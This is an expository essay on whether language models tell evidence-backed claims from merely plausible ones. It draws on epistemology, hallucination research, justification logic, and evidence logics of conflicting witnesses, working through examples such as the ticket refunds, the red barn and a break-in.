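# Whether language models distinguish evidence-backed claims from merely plausible ones

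## What it means for a claim to have evidence behind it

Evidence for a claim is anything that gives a reason to think the claim is true. Many claims sound right without any evidence behind them because they fit what the listener already believes. Language models write both supported and unsupported claims in the same fluent prose. Whether the models distinguish the two matters to anyone who relies on their answers, and researchers have begun to test this.

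If every ticket sold on Monday was refunded and Ana bought her ticket on Monday, then Ana's ticket must have been refunded. The claim that the concert was cancelled is consistent with both statements, and most people would find it easy to believe because cancellations are a familiar reason for refunds. But neither statement is about whether the concert took place. A fault in Monday's card payments would also explain the refunds, and would explain somewhat better why they went to Monday's buyers.

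The two statements support the claim about Ana's ticket, which means they give reason to think it is true. The claim about the concert is merely consistent with the statements, which means they could all be true together. It is also plausible because it seems likely or believable given background knowledge, whether or not anyone has specific evidence for it. Whether the claims are true depends on what happened to the concert and to Ana's money, not on what anyone has reason to think. Confidence is how sure a person or a system is of a claim, and people can be very sure for bad reasons or for none.

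### How these come apart

A claim can easily be consistent with the known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) credits David Hume with observing that many rival hypotheses are usually compatible with everything a person knows. For example, a cancellation, a payment fault and a double-booked hall all fit the two ticket statements, as would many stranger explanations.

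Support does not guarantee truth. Suppose the box office made a mistake in its records, and Ana in fact bought her ticket on Tuesday and got nothing back. Someone who had only the two statements would have had an excellent reason to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) calls such evidence misleading, and adds that a person who follows it is mistaken without being unreasonable. Later evidence can also take support away. If a man says his name is Fritz, that is evidence that it is. Learning that he is a pathological liar removes this support without showing that he has some other name. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. Testimony from a credible witness who knows him as Leopold is a rebutting defeater, because it counts directly against the claim. Whether a person has good reason to believe a claim therefore depends on their total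 evidence, and one favourable piece of it may settle very little.

A claim can also be true with nothing to support it. The number of ducks in the world is either even or odd, but nobody has evidence either way. Feldman and Conee (1985) use this example in *Evidentialism* to show when a person should suspend judgement. Someone who insists that the number is even has a fair chance of being right but no reason to believe it.

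Probability needs more care, because "how probable is this claim?" and "does this evidence support it?" can have opposite answers. On the most common mathematical account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H when H is more probable given E than it was before:

P(H | E) > P(H)

Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test detects 99 per cent of cases but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The result is evidence against the claim that the patient is healthy, yet that claim is still about 98 per cent probable. The philosopher Peter Achinstein objected that raising a claim's probability is not enough to count as evidence for it. News that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz went for a swim makes it slightly more probable that he drowned, he argued, but is hardly evidence that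 he did.

### What a belief rests on

Feldman and Conee's paper gave the standard statement of evidentialism. On this view, belief, disbelief or suspended judgement about a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence they have at that time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the core of a family of theories that can differ over what it takes for evidence to support a belief.

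The main rival to Feldman and Conee's evidentialism is reliabilism. In its simplest form, a belief's justification depends on whether the process that produced it reliably produces true beliefs. The standard test case, from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, is a clairvoyant who comes to believe that the President is in New York. The clairvoyance works, but the clairvoyant has no evidence that it does and no other evidence about the President. A simple reliabilist has to count the belief as justified. Feldman and Conee do not, because the clairvoyant has no reason for holding it. A language model that consistently answers correctly, but has no support for any particular answer, is in a similar position. Its track record may be a good reason for a user to trust it, but that record is evidence about the model and does not show that the model had evidence for what it wrote.

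Feldman and Conee also discuss a man called Alfred, who has good evidence for a claim but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. His belief fits his evidence, so it is justified on their definition. It is still defective, because he doesn't base it on that evidence. They call a belief "well-founded" only if it fits the evidence and is also based on it. Similarly, a language model trained on patterns in text may give a correct answer without basing it on evidence.

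*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies similar ideas to language models. Many researchers credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model may answer "Berlin" to that sentence and "Hamburg" when the wording changes. If knowledge requires justification, a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. There is no settled view of what would count as justification for a model, but the paper's candidates include written-out reasoning, citations, and methods that trace an answer back to the training data.

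### Which evidence counts

The refunds bear on whether the concert was cancelled only when combined with a further statement, that organisers usually refund tickets when a concert does not take place. Together, they make a cancellation more probable. Some readers will already have taken the refunds as weak evidence of a cancellation, and they are right to, because they know how organisers usually handle refunds.

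The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Koplik spots, which are a reliable sign of measles. Seeing the spots gives a doctor who knows this a reason to diagnose measles, but gives no such reason to someone who has never heard of the connection. Some philosophers therefore treat support as a three-way relation between the evidence, the claim and background knowledge.

An experimenter testing a language model has to choose that third element. The evidence might be what the prompt (the text that the user gives the model) contains. It might be the training data, from which the model acquired its parametric knowledge. This is the information stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Or the experimenter might check the claim against the world. If a newspaper in the training data reported that the concert was off, the claim has support in the training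 data but none in the prompt.

These choices affect how a model is scored. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a hypothetical prompt that says Google was founded in 2001, and a model that answers 1998. The answer is true but contradicts the only evidence in the prompt. A test of general knowledge should mark it correct, while a test of whether the model keeps to a supplied document should mark it wrong.

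Research on "hallucination", the usual word for model output without a proper basis, draws the same distinctions. *HalluLens* (2025) separates output that is inconsistent with the prompt from output that is inconsistent with the training data, and distinguishes both from factual error. Under this scheme, an answer that agrees with the training data but is false because the world has since changed is not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking facts requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas an experimenter can check for hallucination by comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

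### How a language model arrives at a claim

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a vocabulary of some tens of thousands, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

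P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

In the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a high probability to whichever token came next in a vast collection of text. After "they refunded the tickets because the concert was", the word "cancelled" will get a high probability because people have so often written something similar. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that nothing in this training objective refers to the world, so a high probability shows that a string of words is typical, not that it is correct. A probability of 0.7 for the next token estimates how often that token follows such a context, and is not a 70 per cent degree of belief in the finished sentence. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a model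 trained only on astrology, which would give astrologically plausible answers.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has never seen a coin tossed and someone who has watched it land a thousand times may both put the probability of heads at one half. Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, looked for this difference in models working on the text of two novels, defining evidence for a prediction as the model's exposure to relevant text in training. An add-on with 65 parameters, trained to pick out eight-token sequences that the model had never been trained on, scored 0.759, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the model's own next-token probabilities scored 0.493, no better than chance. The add-on seems to have learned to detect how common a sequence looks, rather than exactly which sequences were in the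 model's training text.

Language models may be able to track whether evidence supports a claim, since their training objective specifies what they are rewarded for, but not how they earn the reward. Much human writing consists of proofs, judgments and laboratory reports, in which the next sentence often depends on what the evidence supports. A model that kept track of support would predict such text better than one that did not.

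Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a model which has had only the first stage of training produces correct answers as a by-product. Textbooks contain deliberate examples of wrong answers, so such a model may continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, and still be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Chatbot developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's preferences between responses, with honesty and truthfulness among the criteria. Chan and colleagues argue that this makes correctness part of the target. The target may be imperfect when it comes to evidence, because a person comparing two answers can easily prefer the one that only sounds better supported.

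*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that models have more than surface word patterns to go on. The researchers described invented languages to four models (one of them in two modes) and asked for text in those languages. The rules went against familiar patterns of wording, and the prompts contained no examples of correct output. For every rule, at least one model clearly complied, and for most rules, most models did. The results are preliminary, and following an odd instruction is a different skill from checking a claim against evidence. But Zimmerman and colleagues also conclude that a plausible output does not show what process produced it, and this applies to both skills. To test whether a model responds to evidence rather than plausibility, experimenters need cases in which the two lead to different answers.

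### Three questions

A model that recognises support should, given only the two ticket statements, accept that Ana's ticket was refunded and decline to accept that the concert was cancelled. Logicians can make this standard exact by attaching to each claim a symbol that names the reason for it, or by representing evidence as sets of possible situations. Researchers can ask the model for a verdict, or they can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it when it answers.

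A model can be right in the way Alfred was, because the conclusion resembles sentences that are usually true or because the answer was already in its parametric knowledge. The obvious way to test whether its judgement depends on the support is an ablation, which means removing one element to see whether the output changes. If we delete "Ana bought her ticket on Monday" and the model still reports that the evidence establishes Ana's refund, its first answer was correct but gives little reason to think that it depended on the deleted sentence.

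To convey support, a model's wording has to separate the claims that have evidence behind them from those that do not. The sentence "Ana's ticket was refunded because the concert was cancelled" fails to do this, because it gives the reader no sign that the two statements support only its first half. Speakers who assert something commit themselves to its truth, and a hedge such as "probably" or "it seems" weakens that commitment. Researchers often judge a model's expressions of confidence by their calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the claims it puts at 80 per cent are true. Aboulalaâ warns that good calibration about which token comes next does not carry over to which assertions are true. Even good calibration about assertions is not enough to convey support, because anyone who answers "50 per cent" to a thousand questions like the one about the ducks will be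 well calibrated without having evidence on any of them.

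## Justification logic and the red barn

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Its standard version goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka in the 1950s and 1960s, and describes what a person believes by means of the situations, or "possible worlds", that the person considers possible. The person believes F if F is true in all of them:

□F is true at world w if and only if F is true at every world accessible from w

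A world is accessible from w if it is consistent with everything the person believes at w. For knowledge, logicians add the principle □F → F, because nobody can know something false.

This definition doesn't mention reasons. Suppose Ben has read the two statements about Monday's tickets. He also has a hunch that the concert was cancelled, and it is so strong that he no longer considers anything else possible. "Ana's ticket was refunded" and "the concert was cancelled" are then both true in every world accessible to him, so each gets the same □. The notation can't record that he has a reason to believe only the first. It also can't distinguish claims that are true in exactly the same worlds. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both true in every world, so anyone who believes that 0 = 0 counts as believing Fermat's Last Theorem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic*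 (2011) contrasts this with how people talk. Someone asked how they know that Abraham Lincoln was tall will mention books and photographs, and will almost certainly not reply that he was tall in every situation compatible with their knowledge.

### Giving the reason a name

Justification logic replaces □F with t:F, which reads "t is a justification for F". The justification term t names a particular reason. It may be a variable such as x or y, which stands for an unspecified reason, or a constant such as a or c, which stands for a reason that is not analysed further. Terms can also combine into longer terms. The logic gives rules for reasoning about reasons we already have, but it does not define what makes something a reason for F.

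The idea came from mathematics. In 1933 Kurt Gödel studied a logic in which □F meant that F is provable. But if "provable" means provable in one particular formal system, the rules of that logic imply that the system can prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a 1938 lecture Gödel suggested using statements of the form "t is a proof of F" instead. The lecture was not published until 1995, and by then Sergei Artemov had rediscovered the idea and developed it into the Logic of Proofs. Artemov's *The Logic of Justification* (2008) gave the wider field its name and applied it to philosophers' puzzles about knowledge.

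All the main justification logics share a rule called application. If s is a reason to think that F implies G, and t is a reason to think that F is true, then s and t together are a reason to think that G is true:

s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G)

The dot records that the conclusion came from combining s with t. The matching principle in standard epistemic logic, □(F → G) → (□F → □G), does not record this.

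Most of these logics also have a sum operation, which pools reasons:

s:F → [s+t]:F  and  t:F → [s+t]:F

If one volume of an encyclopedia contains a sufficient justification for F, so does any pair of volumes that includes it.

People also rely on logical truths, such as "if F and G are both true, then so is F". Constants name the reasons for these, and a constant specification lists which axioms have a constant, in entries such as c:A. If the list is empty, nobody can derive any statement of the form t:F without premises. The encyclopedia describes this as the logic of an absolutely sceptical agent, who can still work out that if x justifies A and y justifies B, then some further term justifies F. If every axiom has a constant, then whenever F follows from some premises, and each premise has a justification, there is a term that justifies F. Kokkinis, Maksimović and colleagues state this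 much stronger result in *First Steps towards Probabilistic Justification Logic*. One builds the term by going through the derivation, writing a constant for each axiom and a dot for each step from "F implies G" and F to G.

The next axiom, factivity, makes justifications infallible:

t:F → F

This is right for mathematical proofs, since a correct proof cannot have a false conclusion, but wrong for most other evidence. In the earlier box office example, let y name the mistaken records and M the claim that Ana bought her ticket on Monday. Then y:M is true, but M is false. The basic system, J, therefore leaves factivity out. Adding it gives the system JT.

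The Logic of Proofs also has a proof-checking operation:

t:F → !t:(t:F)

Here !t names a reason to think that t justifies F, such as a referee's report on a proof or the output of a program that has verified it. Such a reason is always available for a formal proof, because checking one is mechanical. It may not be available for the box office's records, because a person needs to know something about how the box office keeps them to have a reason to think they support M.

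### The red barn

The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke devised a puzzle that shows why the terms are useful. In Fred Dretske's simplified version, a driver doesn't know that the area is scattered with papier-mâché barns. The driver looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn. Most people would say the driver does not know this, since a fake would have led to the same belief. But the barn is red and none of the fakes are, so the driver seems to know that there is a red barn ahead. Any red barn is a barn, so the driver seems to know something without knowing an obvious consequence of it.

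Let B stand for "the object is a barn" and D for "the object is red". In epistemic logic, with □ for belief, the case looks like this:

1. □B (the driver believes that the object is a barn)
2. □(B ∧ D) (the driver believes that it is a red barn)
3. □(B ∧ D → B) (the driver believes a logical truth)
4. □(B ∧ D) → □B (from line 3, because □ distributes over "implies")
5. □B (from lines 2 and 4)

In the story, the driver knows lines 2 and 3 but only believes line 1. The driver should also know line 5, since they can deduce it from what they know. But line 5 is the same formula as line 1.

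In justification logic each belief comes with its reason. Let u be the driver's reason for believing that the object is a barn, v the reason for believing that it is a red barn, and a the reason for accepting the logical truth:

1. u:B
2. v:(B ∧ D)
3. a:(B ∧ D → B)
4. a:(B ∧ D → B) → (v:(B ∧ D) → [a·v]:B) (application)
5. v:(B ∧ D) → [a·v]:B (from lines 3 and 4)
6. [a·v]:B (from lines 2 and 5)

Line 6 is knowledge and line 1 is not, which is consistent because they are different formulas. The term u stands for the object's barn-like appearance, which the fakes share. The term a·v stands for a separate justification for the same conclusion, in which the driver sees a red barn and infers that it is a barn. Noticing the colour lets the driver know that the object is a barn, but it doesn't strengthen u.

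The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic* objects to using two boxes, one for knowledge and one for belief, because this would separate the two lines only by their labels, when the real difference is that they have different reasons. The objection is fair, but the derivation depends on labels too. Nothing in lines 1 to 6 shows that v gives the driver knowledge and u does not. We know this from the story about where the fakes are and what colour they are.

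### The tickets again

The ticket example needs only one step. Let M stand for "Ana bought her ticket on Monday", R for "Ana's ticket was refunded" and C for "the concert was cancelled". The statement that every ticket sold on Monday was refunded gives M → R when we apply it to Ana's ticket. With x and y naming the reasons for the two statements, we have x:(M → R) and y:M, and application gives:

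[x·y]:R

The term x·y lists what the conclusion depends on. If we remove y:M, we can no longer derive [x·y]:R. An ablation should show the same dependence in a language model that bases its answer on the evidence.

We cannot derive t:C for any term t. Suppose that M → R and M are both true, that x and y are infallible reasons for them, and that the concert went ahead. These assumptions are consistent. If t:C followed from x:(M → R) and y:M, factivity would make C true, and the concert could not have gone ahead. So t:C does not follow even in JT, where every reason is infallible, and it cannot follow in J, which has fewer axioms.

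Adding that organisers give refunds when a concert is cancelled does not help. It gives us a reason z for C → R, but application only goes from C to R. To reach C, we would need a reason w for R → C, the claim that a refund means a cancellation. We could then derive [w·[x·y]]:C, and anyone reading the term would see that the conclusion relies on w.

Failing to derive t:C does not prove that t doesn't justify C. Artemov (2018), in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, considers premises of exactly this form, together with an unrelated claim, and shows that the basic rules allow x·y to justify the unrelated claim as well. The rules set only a minimum for what a combined reason supports. Artemov also describes models in which a combined reason supports only what application produces, and each reason supports at most one statement. In those models, x·y justifies the refund and nothing else.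 A strict examiner can get the same effect by accepting a claim only when someone can derive a term for it from the given reasons.

A claim F has support from a set of given reasons if there is some term t such that t:F follows from them. F is consistent with the given statements if its negation does not follow from them or, equivalently, if F and the statements can all be true together. Showing support therefore requires a derivation of the claim, but showing consistency does not. "The concert was cancelled" and "the concert went ahead" are both consistent with the two ticket statements, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either claim.

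Some logicians have given consistency its own notation. In epistemic logic, ◇F means "F is possible", and the encyclopedia describes a 2021 system with a second kind of term, a witness term, that stands for a situation in which F is true. *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)* (2025) likewise has "proof terms" and "satisfiers". In such a system, we could describe one situation in which the concert was cancelled and another in which it went ahead, and still have no proof term for either claim.

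### When t:F is true

The usual semantics for justification logic comes from Melvin Fitting, who added reasons to the possible worlds of epistemic logic in 2005. In a Fitting model, t:F is true at a world w if and only if two conditions hold:

- F is true at every world accessible from w.
- t is admissible evidence for F at w.

The encyclopedia compares admissible evidence to evidence that a court lets a jury examine, which is relevant to the claim but may not establish it. The evidence function specifies which terms are admissible for which formulas at which worlds. It has to conform to the axioms, so if s is admissible for F → G and t for F, then s·t must be admissible for G.

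A person can therefore fail to have a justified belief in F in two ways. They may still consider it possible that F is false, or they may have ruled that out without a suitable reason. Ben's hunch fails in the second way. C is true in all the worlds he considers possible, so □C is true, but if no term is admissible for C, then t:C is false for every t. A language model that states something confidently because it sounds right would be in much the same position.

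Fitting also described "fully explanatory" models, in which there is a justification for everything the agent believes, so Ben could not exist in one. Similarly, we can turn any theorem of the simplest standard epistemic logic into a theorem of J by replacing its boxes with suitable terms. This is why the encyclopedia can read □F as "for some x, x:F". But the result covers only logical truths, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular person had a reason for a belief about a concert.

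Having a reason is also different from using it, as the earlier example of Alfred showed. Artemov's 2018 paper builds this difference into the models. Each reason is simply the set of formulas that it justifies, and two further sets sort the reasons. The set 𝒜 contains the reasons that the agent accepts, and the set ℰ contains those that produce knowledge, all of which must be factive. Belief and knowledge then have definitions:

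- The agent believes F if some t in 𝒜 justifies F.
- The agent knows F if some t in both 𝒜 and ℰ justifies F.

Artemov's main example is from Bertrand Russell. In 1912, a man thinks that Britain's previous Prime Minister had a last name starting with B. He is right, because Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman held the office, but his reason for thinking so is that he has mistaken Arthur Balfour for the previous Prime Minister. The right reason, r, and the wrong reason, w, both justify the claim about the letter, but the man accepts w, and only r produces knowledge. The only reasons that he accepts and that also produce knowledge are those built entirely from constants, and they justify only logical truths and their consequences. So the man has a justified true belief about the letter, but he does not know it.

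Artemov concedes that two boxes could have handled the red barn, but they are not enough for Russell's case. There, the man has an accepted reason for the claim, and a knowledge-producing reason for it exists. In a logic that recorded only these two facts, he would count as knowing the claim, because the logic could not show that the facts concern different reasons. Factivity does not identify the bad reason either. Since the claim is true, "if w justifies it, then it is true" is also true, however poor w is.

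In an arithmetical version, someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. Anyone who marked only the answer would give full credit. Artemov's models can represent the difference between a right reason and a wrong one, but they do not analyse why some reasons produce knowledge and others do not, so someone has to decide that before applying the logic.

### Weak reasons and overturned reasons

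The terms considered so far don't show how strong a reason is. Seeing Ana collect her refund is a reason to believe that she got it, and so is hearing about it from a friend of a friend, but both are written as t:R. Reasons also don't get weaker as they combine, so the conclusion of a long chain of doubtful steps looks just as secure as its premises. This also makes the treatment of the concert too severe. The refunds are weak evidence of a cancellation, but in J we can only add a full reason for R → C or leave the connection out.

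Kokkinis and colleagues deal with strength by combining justification logic with probability. Their models consist of many possible worlds, each with its own facts about which reasons justify what, and the probability of a formula is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The probabilistic version of application is:

if P(u:(F → G)) ≥ r and P(v:F) ≥ s, then P([u·v]:G) ≥ r × s

This holds only when the two premises are independent. If x justifies the refund rule with probability 0.9, and y justifies Ana's Monday purchase with probability 0.8, then x·y justifies her refund with probability at least 0.72. Without independence, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.7, because the 10 per cent of cases in which x fails and the 20 per cent in which y fails might never overlap. The difference is small here but grows when the reasons are weaker. With two reasons at 0.5, the product is 0.25 and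 the guaranteed minimum without independence is zero. Milnikel's earlier system, proposed in *The Logic of Uncertain Justifications* (2013), has the product rule as an axiom and so assumes independence.

*Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2018) objects to both systems. In Milnikel's, a single reason can support both a claim and its negation to degree 0.7. In the system of Kokkinis and colleagues, no formula properly represents a reason that makes a claim probable. The second objection seems right, since P(t:F) ≥ 0.9 means that t very probably justifies F, not that t makes F 90 per cent probable. The paper's own system attaches the degree directly to t:F and replaces the product with the more cautious r + s − 1.

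None of these systems lets new evidence weaken an old reason. Under the sum axiom, if t justifies F, then t+u justifies F for any u. In the earlier example of the man who says that his name is Fritz, let t be his statement and u the discovery that he is a pathological liar. Then t+u still justifies "his name is Fritz". *Justification Logics in a Fuzzy Setting* (Ghari, 2014) gives each reason a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, but still requires t+u to be at least as certain as t. Ghari defends this requirement by arguing that adding another justification strengthens the first. That is reasonable if u is a second witness who agrees, but not if u is evidence that the first witness lies.

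Dropping the sum axiom, as Artemov does in the 2018 paper, is not enough to fix this. In classical logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more, so t:F still holds whatever the person learns later. Conflicting evidence causes an even worse problem. If t justifies C and s justifies C → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, then s·t justifies ⊥. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with enough constants every claim has a term that justifies it. Logicians who represent evidence as sets of possible situations can avoid this.

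Stipe Pandžić's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021) keeps the terms and makes the reasoning defeasible, which means that later information can overturn it. The chapter adds default rules of this form:

t:F :: [u·t]:G / [u·t]:G

If t justifies F, and it is consistent to assume that u·t justifies G, then u·t is a defeasible reason for G. Pandžić extends an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Petersen is Swedish, which is a defeasible reason to think he is not Roman Catholic. Learning that his parents emigrated from Austria gives a reason to deny that being Swedish is evidence about his religion. This undercuts the first reason without showing that he is Catholic. Remembering that he went to the Catholic cathedral in Stockholm at Christmas is a direct reason to think he is. When all three rules are available, the undercut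 reason no longer counts, and the accepted conclusion is that Petersen is Catholic.

A default rule can also account for the refunds. We already have [x·y]:R, and if u stands for the rule of thumb that refunds usually mean a cancellation, then u·[x·y] is a defeasible reason for C. An announcement that Monday's card payments were faulty would undercut that reason, and we would again have no reason either way. The rule uses consistency only to check a conclusion that u already supports. Without u, we would have no reason to believe there was a cancellation, even though one is consistent with everything we know.

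Pandžić's rules help less when two reasons conflict and neither is undercut. If the man says his name is Fritz and a credible witness says it is Leopold, applying either default makes it inconsistent to apply the other. This leaves two sets of conclusions, one for each name. Choosing between them requires judging how far to trust the man and the witness, but the default rules contain no weights.

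## Evidence logics and conflicting witnesses

Witnesses often contradict each other, and whoever hears them still has to decide what to believe. Justification terms handle this badly, because two conflicting reasons can combine into a reason for anything. *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011) instead represents a piece of evidence as a non-empty set of possible situations. The evidence gives a person some reason to think that the actual situation is in the set. If a neighbour reports that someone broke into the box office before midnight, the evidence is the set of situations in which the break-in happened before midnight.

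A claim is also a set of situations, namely those in which it is true. A person has evidence for a claim P if some piece of evidence X lies wholly inside P:

X ⊆ P

The neighbour's report is therefore also evidence that the break-in happened before 1 a.m.

An evidence model consists of a set W of possible situations, a collection of pieces of evidence, each of which is a set of those situations, and a record of which basic statements are true in which situations. W always counts as a piece of evidence, since the person knows that one of the situations is actual. There are few other restrictions, so a piece may be false, meaning that the actual situation lies outside it, and two pieces may have no situation in common. Even with only two situations, one where a statement is true and one where it is false, a person can have evidence for the statement, evidence against it, both or neither.

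### Three witnesses

Suppose the break-in happened between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., and situations 1 to 4 stand for the four hours in order. An investigator has three reports:

- The neighbour puts the break-in before midnight: {1,2}.
- A night porter puts it between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m.: {2,3}.
- A taxi driver puts it after midnight: {3,4}.

The neighbour and the driver cannot both be right. To work out what the investigator should believe, van Benthem and Pacuit use bodies of evidence. A body of evidence is a collection of pieces in which every finite selection has at least one situation in common. It is maximal if no other available piece can join it without breaking this condition. The investigator believes P if and only if P contains every situation that all the pieces in a maximal body share, and this holds for every maximal body F:

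⋂F ⊆ P for every maximal body F

There are two maximal bodies of evidence, both of which include W, which does not change the result. One combines the neighbour's and porter's accounts, which are true together only in situation 2. The other combines the porter's and driver's accounts, which are true together only in situation 3. The investigator therefore believes exactly the claims that are true in both situations.

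| Claim about the break-in | True in | One report supports it | A combination supports it | The investigator believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before midnight | {1,2} | yes | yes | no |
| Between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. | {2,3} | yes | yes | yes |
| Between 11 p.m. and midnight | {2} | no | yes | no |
| In the first or the third hour | {1,3} | no | yes | no |
| In the first hour | {1} | no | no | no |
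| Through a window | part of each hour | no | no | no |

The investigator has evidence that the break-in happened before midnight but doesn't believe it, because the porter's and the driver's reports together point to situation 3. No single witness narrows the time to the hour before midnight. The investigator has evidence for that claim only after combining the neighbour's report with the porter's.

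The porter and the driver support the claim about the first or third hour, even though it looks like an arbitrary guess, because {3} lies inside {1,3}. The claim about the window is compatible with everything the investigator believes, but nothing supports it. To represent this claim, we have to split each hour into a situation where the burglar used a window and one where the burglar used the door. No witness said which the burglar used, so every report, and every overlap between reports, includes both versions of each hour it covers, and none of them lies inside "through a window".

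The ticket example works in the same way. One piece of evidence is that every ticket bought on Monday was refunded, and the other is that Ana bought hers on Monday. Neither piece alone establishes that Ana got a refund, but she got one in every situation compatible with both. The concert was cancelled in only some of those situations. Someone with only these two pieces of evidence therefore believes that Ana's ticket was refunded but has no belief about whether the concert was cancelled.

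When witnesses conflict, support from some combination of reports is easy to find. Of the 15 non-empty sets of the four hours, 8 have support from a single report, 12 have support from some combination, and the investigator believes only 4. The 12 include {2} and {3}, which contradict each other, so a sensible investigator cannot believe everything that some combination supports.

### Ranking the situations

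The evidence also ranks the situations by plausibility. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2018), in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, define one situation as at least as plausible as a second if every piece of evidence that allows the second also allows the first. Only the neighbour's report allows situation 1, and it also allows 2, so 2 is at least as plausible as 1. Similarly, 3 is at least as plausible as 4. Neither 2 nor 3 ranks above the other, because the neighbour's report allows 2 but not 3, and the driver's allows 3 but not 2. These two situations are the most plausible, and the investigator believes whatever is true in both.

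"Plausible" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the ranking depends entirely on the evidence in the model. If the investigator knows that burglars tend to strike late, situation 3 may seem more likely than situation 2, but the ranking will not change unless this knowledge goes into the model as another piece of evidence.

The ranking also doesn't depend on how many witnesses there are. If ten more people repeat the neighbour's report, the model still contains the set {1,2} only once. This is reasonable if they are passing on what the neighbour told them, but not if they each saw the break-in themselves. The models don't record how reliable a witness is either. The porter's report prevails because it is compatible with each of the others, and it would still prevail if the porter had been half asleep.

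Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada (2017), in *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures*, represent trust by letting one argument attack another without being attacked in return. In their example, Tom asks colleagues about a new animal at the zoo. Some say it is a penguin, some a pterosaur and some a bat. Two colleagues he particularly trusts say that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. On van Benthem and Pacuit's definition, Tom believes only that it is one of the three animals. On Shi and colleagues' definition, he believes both trusted reports but not their conjunction, even though he can infer from them that the animal is a pterosaur.

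### An argument that nothing contradicts

Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2016), in *Justified Belief and the Topology of Evidence*, keep the same models but define belief through arguments, in three steps:

- Combined evidence is any non-empty overlap of finitely many pieces of evidence.
- An argument for P is a union of one or more sets of combined evidence, all of which lie inside P. It can therefore offer several routes to the same conclusion.
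- A justification for P is an argument for P that has at least one situation in common with every set of combined evidence, and so with every other argument.

A person believes P if and only if there is a justification for P. The arguments, together with the empty set, form a topology, a family of sets closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions.

In the break-in example, the combined evidence consists of the three reports, the overlaps {2} and {3}, and W. Their unions give eight arguments: {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and W. A justification must overlap both {2} and {3}, so it contains situations 2 and 3. The smallest justification is {2,3}, and the investigator has the same beliefs as before.

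The new definition helps show why the other claims fail. There is an argument that the break-in happened before midnight, but the driver's report contradicts it. The only argument for {1,3} is {3}, which contradicts the neighbour's report. There is no argument for "through a window". An investigator who rejected the driver's report would have a justification for "before midnight" but still no reason to believe that the burglar used a window.

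The change repairs a defect that appears only when there are infinitely many pieces of evidence. In an example from Shi and colleagues, there is a piece of evidence for every whole number n that an unknown whole number is at least n. Any finite selection of these pieces is consistent, so together they form a single maximal body. But no whole number satisfies all of them, so their overlap is empty. Since the empty set lies inside every claim, the person believes everything under van Benthem and Pacuit's definition, including contradictions.

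Under the new definition, nobody can believe a contradiction, because an argument is never empty. But the person still believes, for each n, that the number is at least n. These beliefs cannot all be true, although any finite selection of them can. The two definitions agree when there are only finitely many pieces of evidence, so the new one would make no difference to a test in which a language model reads a few documents.

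Baltag and colleagues also define a fallible kind of knowledge, in which a person knows P if some justification for P is true in the actual situation. A justified true belief is not enough, because the belief might be true while every justification for it is false. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) adds a distinction that these models lack, between the evidence a person has and the evidence they could find, such as a security recording that nobody has watched.

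### Adding and removing evidence

Van Benthem and Pacuit treat a change in the evidence as an operation that turns one model into another. Adding evidence for P puts the set P into the collection. The person doesn't have to believe P, only to take it into account. If another witness puts the break-in between 11 p.m. and midnight, the investigator adds {2}, but no belief changes because the porter and the driver still point to 3.

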